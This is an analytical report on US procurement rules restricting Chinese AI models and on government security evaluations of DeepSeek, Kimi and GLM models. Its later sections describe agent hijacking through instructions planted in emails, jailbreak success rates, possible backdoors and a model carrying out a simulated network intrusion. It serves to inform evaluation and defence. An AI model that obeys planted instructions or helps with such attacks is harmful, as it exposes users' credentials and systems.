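The order almost certainly also covers an agency's use of the original R1 weights through an American cloud provider. DeepSeek made the model, so it is a DeepSeek product whoever supplies it, and even if the product were considered the provider's service, the third-party phrase would cover it. The stated reasons support this reading. Mullin limits his complaint about account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", so his department evidently knew that other companies host the models, but he did not exempt them. His sentence about malware concerns the models wherever they run.

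It is less clear what the agency would have to remove. A cloud provider may offer hundreds of models, and giving up the whole service because R1 is among them would be absurd. Blocking R1 for the agency's account ought to be enough, though the order does not say so.

Fine-tuned derivatives are slightly harder to classify. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had led it to avoid, and released the result as R1 1776. Because this model is DeepSeek's weights with adjustments, "developed using DeepSeek implementations" describes it well, and I.T. departments should assume that the order covers such models. But the order doesn't specify how much a model must change before it no longer counts. A company might retrain R1 for an afternoon or for months, or merge it with several other models until DeepSeek's contribution is small.

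The order's coverage depends less on where a model originated than on who released it. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama are built on Meta's weights, but the order would cover them as DeepSeek products even without the third-party phrase.

The order's reach is most uncertain when another firm trains its own model on DeepSeek's outputs. In 2025, Nvidia, the American chip company, used answers from DeepSeek's R1 to train its Llama-Nemotron models, which contain none of DeepSeek's weights. The order still covers them if read broadly, because Nvidia ran a DeepSeek model to develop them. A narrower reading excludes them, since it covers only products that contain a DeepSeek model or send requests to one.

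The narrow reading seems better. The act is about risks from products and suppliers, and none of Mullin's points about servers, accounts or the app applies to an Nvidia model on an agency's machine. The broad reading also has no clear limit, since it would cover an accounting program if one of its programmers had once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. However, a model trained on R1's answers can pick up some of R1's behavior, so an official who distrusts R1 might distrust that model too. Mullin did not make that argument, but a cautious supplier would still want a written definition before selling such a model to a civilian agency.

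Read literally, "DeepSeek implementations" seems to include the company's programming libraries, though few officials may have had these in mind. In early 2025 DeepSeek published several libraries that make models run faster, and vLLM, a popular program for running models from any developer, can use some of them. An agency that runs only American models could therefore have DeepSeek code on its servers. This code can be inspected in a way that weights cannot, so the security case for removing it is weak.

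### What contractors have to do

Mullin addressed the order to agencies, but contractors' duties come from a standard clause that the government began adding to contracts in December 2023. The clause forbids contractors to supply anything that an applicable FASCSA order bars, or to use it in carrying out the contract. A consultant who used the DeepSeek app to draft a report for a civilian agency would therefore break the rule even if no DeepSeek product reached the agency's computers. Mullin seems to have had such cases in mind, because his warning about sensitive data mentions vendors as well as employees.

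The order does not ban American businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. The same consultant can therefore still use it for private clients.

Under the 2023 clause, contractors must check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that discovers it has supplied or used a barred product must report this within three business days and explain what it has done in response within another ten business days. It must also pass these duties on to its subcontractors, including those that sell ordinary commercial software.

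The clause imposes a lighter duty to search than to report, requiring only a "reasonable inquiry" into information the company already has, not an audit. A contractor that buys a customer-service chatbot from a start-up that has never disclosed its base model could search its own records, find no mention of DeepSeek and comply with the clause, even if the chatbot runs on R1. A stricter rule would require sellers to disclose the base model, which would help honest companies as well as the agencies.

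### Beijing's objection and the wider effects

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", according to the TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. She promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. Her complaint is fair when applied to the order's sentence on malware, for which the order gives little support, but it does not address the case against the hosted service.

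Mullin argues that DeepSeek creates "multiple threat vectors" for federal systems and that the government should not wait for a leak before acting. Johnson reports that agencies had previously used their own discretion to block models like DeepSeek's, as the Commerce Department had confirmed in 2025. The order replaced those separate decisions with a common rule. Including self-hosted weights in that rule needs a further argument, either that checking them is too difficult or that the benefits of using them are too small to justify the effort. Mullin's stated reasons include neither argument, though either could be right.

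The order is also narrower than some of its reasons suggest. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, although Johnson notes that Moonshot AI and Alibaba have worried officials too. The order would let an agency replace DeepSeek's app with one from Moonshot, which is subject to the same Chinese laws. This gap exists because the Council's procedure examines suppliers one at a time. Oddly, an agency may have to remove an American company's R1 derivative from an isolated server but remain free under the order to send prompts to a different company in Beijing.

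In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI separately accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of taking "billions of tokens" from American models for distillation. The order was issued six weeks earlier and, as Bot Mutiny notes, does not cite the advisory. The accusation would have added little to the case for removing DeepSeek, because copying an American model may harm the company that built it but does not make the copy more dangerous to an agency that runs it.

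The administration was more hesitant about trade measures. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in June that Washington had held off putting DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the listing the year before. The FASCSA order was the milder step because it restricts what agencies may buy from a foreign firm, while the Entity List restricts what companies may sell to one. The same caution might explain why Homeland Security took almost three months to publish the order, but this is a guess.

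DeepSeek has 60 days from receiving notice to challenge the order in court. That period ended in September if the department notified the company on 24 July, but it runs until 19 December if the first notice was the publication on 20 October. The judges would probably find enough support for the ban on the hosted service, and DeepSeek would have a stronger case against the third-party phrase. An American company that sells an R1 derivative probably could not bring that challenge itself, because the act gives the right to petition to parties that officials have notified of an order, and this order names only DeepSeek.

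## American procurement rules that name countries

The Homeland Security order names only DeepSeek, so agencies can switch to another Chinese company's app. A rule that covers whole countries would prevent that. A bill to create one has been before Congress since June 2025, and in December 2025 Congress passed a partial version for the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, went further and proposed to buy only American AI.

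### The No Adversarial AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the DeepSeek order, list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The bill borrows the term "covered nation" from a military procurement law instead of naming the adversaries itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists the four covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

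A company counts as a "foreign adversary entity" if it has its headquarters, domicile or main place of business in one of those countries, or is organised under that country's laws. A company based anywhere also counts if such people or firms together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly. Anyone under the direction or control of any of these people or companies counts too, with no minimum ownership stake.

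The Council would have 60 days to draw up the list, and the White House budget office would have 180 days to publish it. Agencies would have to review listed AI within 90 days, so they might act on the list months before suppliers could read it. The Council would update the list at least every 180 days.

Under the bill, a product can come off the list only if its owner certifies that no foreign adversary produced or developed it and supplies evidence, and the Council certifies the same. Passing every security test the government runs would not be enough to remove a model.

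The relevant section of the No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) would only require agency heads to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, using a power that the 2018 supply chain act already gave them. This is weaker than the bill's title and the section's heading, "Prohibition", suggest, although Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* also describes the section as a prohibition. Agency heads could make exceptions for research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and mission-critical functions, provided they notified the budget office and Congress.

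The bill's drafting also leaves a gap. The list covers AI made by a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country. The ownership tests apply only to a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", which appears only in the instructions to agencies on what to review. Under a literal reading, the Council would list AI developed by the Chinese state but not models from DeepSeek, a private company. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill, surely meant to include private companies, but a supplier's lawyers would notice the gap.

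Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act on 25 June 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one of the AI bills it follows as enacted, a law against non-consensual intimate images. Moolenaar's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

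### The December 2025 defence and intelligence provisions

Congress legislated on Chinese AI in Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines two groups of developers and treats them very differently.

The first group consists of DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to require the removal of their AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. Contractors may not use that AI to perform Pentagon contracts.

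The second, much larger group includes AI companies based in a covered nation and companies on either of two government lists, one of foreign parties under trade restrictions and one of firms with links to the Chinese military. It also includes companies under "unmitigated" foreign ownership, control or influence by a covered nation. For this group, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude AI he determines to be a national security risk. Contractors must also comply with any such guidance he issues.

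This section of the law bans DeepSeek's models outright and lets the Secretary decide whether to ban Alibaba's and Moonshot's. The Congressional Research Service's summary overstates the section's scope by describing it as a general ban on AI from covered nations. The law firm Freshfields is more accurate in saying that the provisions "primarily target" one corporate family, and it compares them to the 2018 ban on Huawei equipment.

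Section 1532 covers AI that DeepSeek "developed", so it applies to R1 on the Pentagon's own servers as well as to the app. It does not mention derivative models, and it seems to cover "successor" AI only if DeepSeek or High Flyer developed that too. The Secretary can waive the bans case by case, for purposes much like those in Moolenaar's bill, and must then take whatever steps he thinks necessary to limit the risk.

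Section 6604 applies to the intelligence agencies, and AGORA lists it as "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems". The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to develop standards for implementing it. As its title suggests, the section covers only DeepSeek, not other Chinese developers. Its ban on an "application" covers downloaded weights less clearly than section 1532 does.

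A defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is now before Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the committee drafts include provisions on AI procurement but does not make clear whether they would change section 1532. The 2025 text applies until Congress amends it.

### The purchasing agency's "American AI systems"

GSA runs the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies buy from, so its terms affect far more than its own offices. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under paragraph (e)(2), contractors and their suppliers could use "only American AI Systems". The draft also prohibited any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

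GSA's draft AI contract clause defined "American AI Systems" as systems "developed and produced in the United States", although Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says it left the term undefined. The definition doesn't help much, because it depends on where people did the work, while the ban on components depends on who they worked for. Google does some of its AI research through a British subsidiary, so on a strict reading even Gemini might have failed to qualify. The draft also treated French models the same as Chinese ones, so it can't have been based on a concern about Chinese law.

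American companies weren't guaranteed a place in the catalogue either. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Baker Botts, another law firm, says the Pentagon demanded that a vendor accept "any lawful use" of its models. When the vendor refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from the catalogue.

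Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the draft met "immediate and significant industry criticism". On 17 June, GSA published a new version that replaced the ban with a preference. It required contractors to "maximize" their use of language models developed, managed and operated by companies incorporated in the United States and free of foreign control. Crowell & Moring reports that the new version allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, if they created no security or foreign-control risk.

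Some firm limits remained, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). No foreign government could control the model or have the power to compel disclosure of government data, and no adversary government could develop, manage or operate it. The limit on compelled disclosure is the most sensible test of whether a model is foreign in any of these texts, because it addresses the actual problem with a Chinese-hosted service. An American contractor that ran Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers could plausibly meet it, since Alibaba would have no government data to disclose.

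GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause over the summer, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Many objections concerned "flowdown", the rule that a contractor must pass its duties on to its suppliers. A laboratory that posts weights online may not know that a federal contractor has downloaded them, and it has no reason to sign anything. Nvidia argued that the rule would therefore shut open models out of government contracts. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, objected to answering for systems it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership but called the flowdown duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

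GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from the agency's regulations until formal rulemaking follows. It took effect on 19 October. The clause now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the company had written, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

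GSA's final AI contract clause still has requirements on "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Contractors need not pass these requirements on for open-source components or for a "fully open model", whose code and training data are public along with its weights. Wiley notes that open-weight models do not get this exception.

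That leaves out R1 and most of the leading Chinese models. If a contractor runs Qwen itself, Alibaba handles no government data and so doesn't seem to count as a subcontractor. The contractor would then have no one to pass the origin requirements to and would presumably have to satisfy the government on its own.

Favouring fully open models makes some sense. Unlike the South Australian and Victorian exemptions for local copies, GSA's exemption requires the training data as well as the code, and an inspector might at least find planted examples in that data. But the inspection would be slow, and the exemption does not require anyone to do it.

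### Judging models by their political slant

Another set of purchasing rules applies regardless of a model's national origin. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". According to Crowell & Moring, the budget office's December 2025 guidance required contractors to document and disclose how their models comply, and required agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

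GSA's March draft spelled out the principles. A model had to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". That example shows which models the administration had in mind, but a model that denies the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would also fail the test, whether it came from Beijing or from an American company that had fine-tuned Chinese weights.

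Suppliers also get a chance to fix the problem. Under the June draft, a contractor was liable for the cost of shutting a system down only if it had received written notice of how the model broke the principles and failed to correct it. Retraining can correct a slanted model, but it can't change the model's country of origin.

Behavioural rules also have a weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as bias. The March draft let the government test models against its own benchmarks without disclosing them. The final clause drops the list of principles and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). In the same article,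 Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and said they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

Vagueness is easier to fix in a rule based on a model's answers than in one that names countries, because an agency could publish its test questions and the passing score. The US government's testing body has already scored Chinese models on how much they repeat Communist Party talking points.

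### One supplier under each rule

A federal agency wants to buy an AI assistant from Larkspur, a hypothetical company that is incorporated in Delaware and 25% owned by a Shanghai investment fund. The assistant summarises documents. Larkspur built it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on servers in Virginia.

| Rule | What decides the case | Result for Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Country, 20% ownership or control | Likely to be listed; agencies must consider excluding it |
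| Section 1532 (Pentagon) | DeepSeek or High Flyer; for others, the Secretary's decision | Allowed unless the Secretary acts |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | DeepSeek's application | Not covered |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Any foreign-developed or foreign-controlled component | Banned |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control | Uncertain; no exception for open weights |
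| "Unbiased AI" rules | The model's answers | Depends on testing |

Under Moolenaar's bill, the Shanghai fund's stake is enough to make Larkspur a foreign adversary entity, even if Larkspur replaced Qwen with Meta's Llama. If the fund reduced its stake to 15%, Larkspur would pass the ownership test while still using Qwen, unless the fund controlled it some other way. The Council would then have to decide whether Alibaba had "developed" the fine-tuned model, and the bill doesn't explain how to decide this.

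The Pentagon's rule is more flexible about ownership, because only "unmitigated" foreign influence counts. American defence companies with foreign shareholders can often keep classified work by shutting those shareholders out of sensitive decisions, and Larkspur could try the same. The choice of base model might matter more. If Larkspur had started from R1 and changed it only slightly, the Pentagon would have a good argument that DeepSeek had still developed the result, and the ban would then be automatic. The Homeland Security order would probably also cover that version on civilian systems.

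None of the rules on country or ownership depends on what Larkspur's fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning might have removed Qwen's censorship or made the model easier to jailbreak.

### The case for and against country rules

The best argument for covering whole countries is that Chinese companies have the same legal exposure, so a ban on DeepSeek's hosted service alone is hard to defend. A country rule treats these companies alike and doesn't require a new investigation of each one. The argument is much weaker for self-hosted weights.

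A rule based on where the developer is headquartered is also faster. It applies to a new model on the day of its release, whereas evaluators need time to test the model and have to start again with each new version. Moolenaar's bill would lose some of this speed, because the Council would list AI products and might take six months to add a new one. Section 1532 works better because it defines its wider group by company.

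The hardest argument to answer is that a model may carry hidden risks, because testers can't show that it contains no backdoor. GSA appeared to have a related worry in June, when it asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might secretly change a model to affect the government's data or decisions. An owner can't change a copy that has already been downloaded, so the remaining possibility is that somebody tampered with the model before release.

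The possibility of a backdoor justifies more caution about Chinese weights than about American ones, given the Chinese state's powers, but it doesn't justify using a 20% ownership test to check weights. A backdoor in Qwen would remain if an entirely American-owned company fine-tuned and sold the model. A rule aimed at this risk would require sellers to disclose which models theirs was built from.

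The main objection to country rules is that they are too broad, and GSA's March draft is the clearest example. It would have excluded models from allied countries, and perhaps American models with foreign components, without specifying what harm they might do. Moolenaar's bill is much better targeted but could still cover Larkspur if it trained its own model from scratch in Virginia.

Country rules can also reduce competition. In July 2026 more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models, partly because they help users avoid dependence on a single provider. The signatories have commercial interests in the matter. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that such models run on. They were defending open weights in general, and an agency that can't use Qwen can still choose an American open-weight model. But the agency would lose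 access to the best open model for a task if that model were Chinese, as may often be the case.

The last objection is that a supplier gets no credit for passing tests, as with the removal procedure in Moolenaar's bill. Defenders of the bill could reply that this is deliberate, because a clean test proves little about backdoors. That is a fair answer for backdoors, but not for jailbreaks or political slant, which testers can measure. An official who cites those faults to justify exclusion ought to accept evidence that a particular model doesn't have them.

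### Measures short of a ban

By July 2026, when GSA held a public hearing on its June draft, the administration was weighing several milder measures. Besides the preference for American models, the draft would require contractors to disclose every language model they used and either exercise due diligence over their suppliers or get signed statements of compliance from them. Contractors would also have to report whether anyone had modified a model to comply with foreign laws or policies. This requirement would be useful for Chinese models, many of which are trained to satisfy Beijing's content rules. But it would also produce many harmless disclosures about models adapted to European law, and a contractor that had only downloaded the weights might not know whether a model had been modified this way.

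The government could also review the security of open-weight models before release, but White House officials said in early August that it would review only closed models, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. They said this could change as the technology advances. The government's standards agency has nevertheless tested several of the leading Chinese open-weight models after their release.

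## The US government's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, runs these tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, so it chose foreign models by nationality. CAISI published a report on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and has since tested models from Moonshot AI and from Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai. In the 2025 report, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to manipulate than American ones. By July 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had resisted every publicly known hijacking attack CAISI tried.

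### What CAISI measured in 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 revision R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

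CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using a vendor's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore describe roughly what an agency would get if it hosted its own copy, and they don't cover DeepSeek's app or servers. Nearly all the evidence behind the early device bans was about the app or servers and didn't cover self-hosted copies.

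The most worrying result for an agency was about agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading and sending email. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material the agent is likely to read. Suppose an official asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to send her password to an outside address. The model receives her request and the email as one long text, so it must have been trained to follow her request and ignore the instruction in the email.

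In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. NIST's announcement gives only this ratio, so a buyer can't tell from it how often the agents failed. R1-0528 could have failed 12% of the time against 1% for the American models, or 96% against 8%. The American average can't have been much higher than 8%, because twelve times 8.3% is about 100%.

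When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but sampling error wouldn't explain a gap this wide even if the sample was small. The rates don't measure how useful the responses were, since a model can comply with a request for malware but write malware that doesn't work.

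NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. This was a surprise because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens of reasoning to finish a task.

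### How the American open-weight model compares

Comparing DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 mixes two differences, because GPT-5 is both American and closed. A comparison with gpt-oss, which is American and open, would remove the difference in openness, but NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking or jailbreak figures for it. The announcement uses averages for "frontier" models on hijacking and "reference" models on jailbreaking, without listing the models in each average.

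CAISI published capability figures for gpt-oss in December 2025, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released the month before. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with the better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 representing the closed American models.

| Benchmark | Best closed US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
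| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered a modest improvement on V3.1, beat gpt-oss on seven. However, gpt-oss is a much smaller model and cheaper to run.

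When the 2025 report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a reasonable summary of the closed models' results, at least in cyber and software work. It is wrong for an agency that needs to run a model on its own machines, which rules out GPT-5. Among the models in CAISI's table that such an agency could run, a Chinese one would usually have given better results.

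### Criticism of the report

Lutnick also called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the firm Winsome Marketing, argued that this language and the timing in what it called election season made it impossible to read the government's report as a purely technical assessment. The post accepted that the findings might still be correct and asked readers to separate the data from the "victory lap".

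The point about timing is weak, since 2025 was not a year of national elections. The point about language is better, because CAISI had tested seven models from three companies, but Lutnick drew a conclusion about everything foreign, which would include French and Canadian models that CAISI had not tested. The announcement's wording also encourages this reading, because it compares "DeepSeek" with "U.S. models" throughout and never compares open models with closed ones.

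CAISI addressed some of these doubts in its later reports. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them based on the results. An evaluator who chooses among dozens of benchmarks after testing can make almost any model look bad. The report also included cost results favorable to DeepSeek, which an office trying to discredit Chinese models might have left out.

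### DeepSeek V4 and the reversal on cost

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure like this, it borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of a and d that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. V4 scored similarly to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

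DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with American models only two months old. The difference seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 solved 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, the scores were 44% and 78%. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, intentionally or not, but an unpublished test doesn't have this problem. Agencies can't build such tests for every purchase, so a government evaluator is useful whatever one thinks about the role of national origin.

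The single score doesn't show how much V4's results varied by task. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of the three mathematics benchmarks, at 96% each, but scored 46% on abstract puzzles against GPT-5.5's 79%. An office that wants help with calculations would therefore learn little from the overall estimate of "eight months behind".

The cost result for DeepSeek V4 reversed the 2025 finding, based on the previous generation of models, that Chinese models cost more. CAISI looked for American models that performed about as well as V4 on public benchmarks and were at most slightly more expensive per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then compared the cost of running each model on the tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

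Neither result shows what a government would pay. CAISI used the developers' own token prices, and DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens applies to its hosted service, which civilian agencies may not use. An agency that hosts the weights itself pays for chips and electricity instead, and its cost per task depends largely on how busy it keeps the chips.

### GLM-5.2 and the security gap

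CAISI's most informative report for procurement is its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

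To test hijacking, CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It paired each of four malicious tasks with each of three places to plant the instructions, making twelve combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

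CAISI then used an automated system that writes new attacks for a particular model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test deserves less weight because it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

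GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

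These figures can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because CAISI changed its tests, but they show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist the standard attacks. If an official had used the twelvefold gap to justify banning all Chinese weights, GLM-5.2's results would have removed much of that justification within ten months.

### Causes other than nationality

One likely cause of the gap is that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run separate filters on their servers, which can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model itself would do. In the hijacking and jailbreak tests of 2026, CAISI left these filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. This is fair to buyers because it tests each product as an agency would first receive it. However, it doesn't compare the models' training, and an agency could add its own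 filter to GLM-5.2. The 2025 tests probably had the same imbalance, since outsiders can reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through a service.

Differences in age don't fully explain the security gap between the DeepSeek and American models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the American model Opus 4 both came out in May 2025. DeepSeek released V3.1 three months later, and it was more capable than R1-0528 but less secure. Evidently, models don't become more resistant to attack just by becoming more capable. Developers have to train for resistance, and DeepSeek apparently gave this a lower priority than mathematics and coding.

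CAISI also found a large difference between two versions of the same American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded version resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when CAISI wrote new attacks for it. A low attack success rate on a fixed list may therefore mean only that the developer trained on similar attacks, which could also explain GLM-5.2's perfect result.

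Money plays some part, since safety training takes staff and computing power, and Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, far less than OpenAI's. Yet one Zhipu model resisted hijacking better than the open-weight models CAISI tested from DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a small budget can't be the whole explanation.

Nationality may still matter indirectly. Chinese regulators test models for forbidden content, especially political content, and a developer with limited time will work on what its regulator checks. American companies sell to banks and law firms that ask about hijacking. These pressures would produce an average difference between the two countries' models, and a buyer who knew only a model's nationality could reasonably use it as a rough guide. But an agency that can run CAISI's test on the model itself doesn't need to rely on nationality.

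### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In 2025, CAISI listed weak hacking skills among DeepSeek's shortcomings. By the summer of 2026, governments were testing whether Chinese open-weight models had become too good at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a quick joint study of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and a few days before the weights were due.

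In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI mainly used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the highest level of attack, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

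The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Unlike a real break-in, the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once given initial access.

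For these capability tests, CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' filters to measure the most each model could do. The public can use only the filtered versions, so for a criminal choosing between those and Kimi K3, the Chinese model's disadvantage is probably smaller than in these tests.

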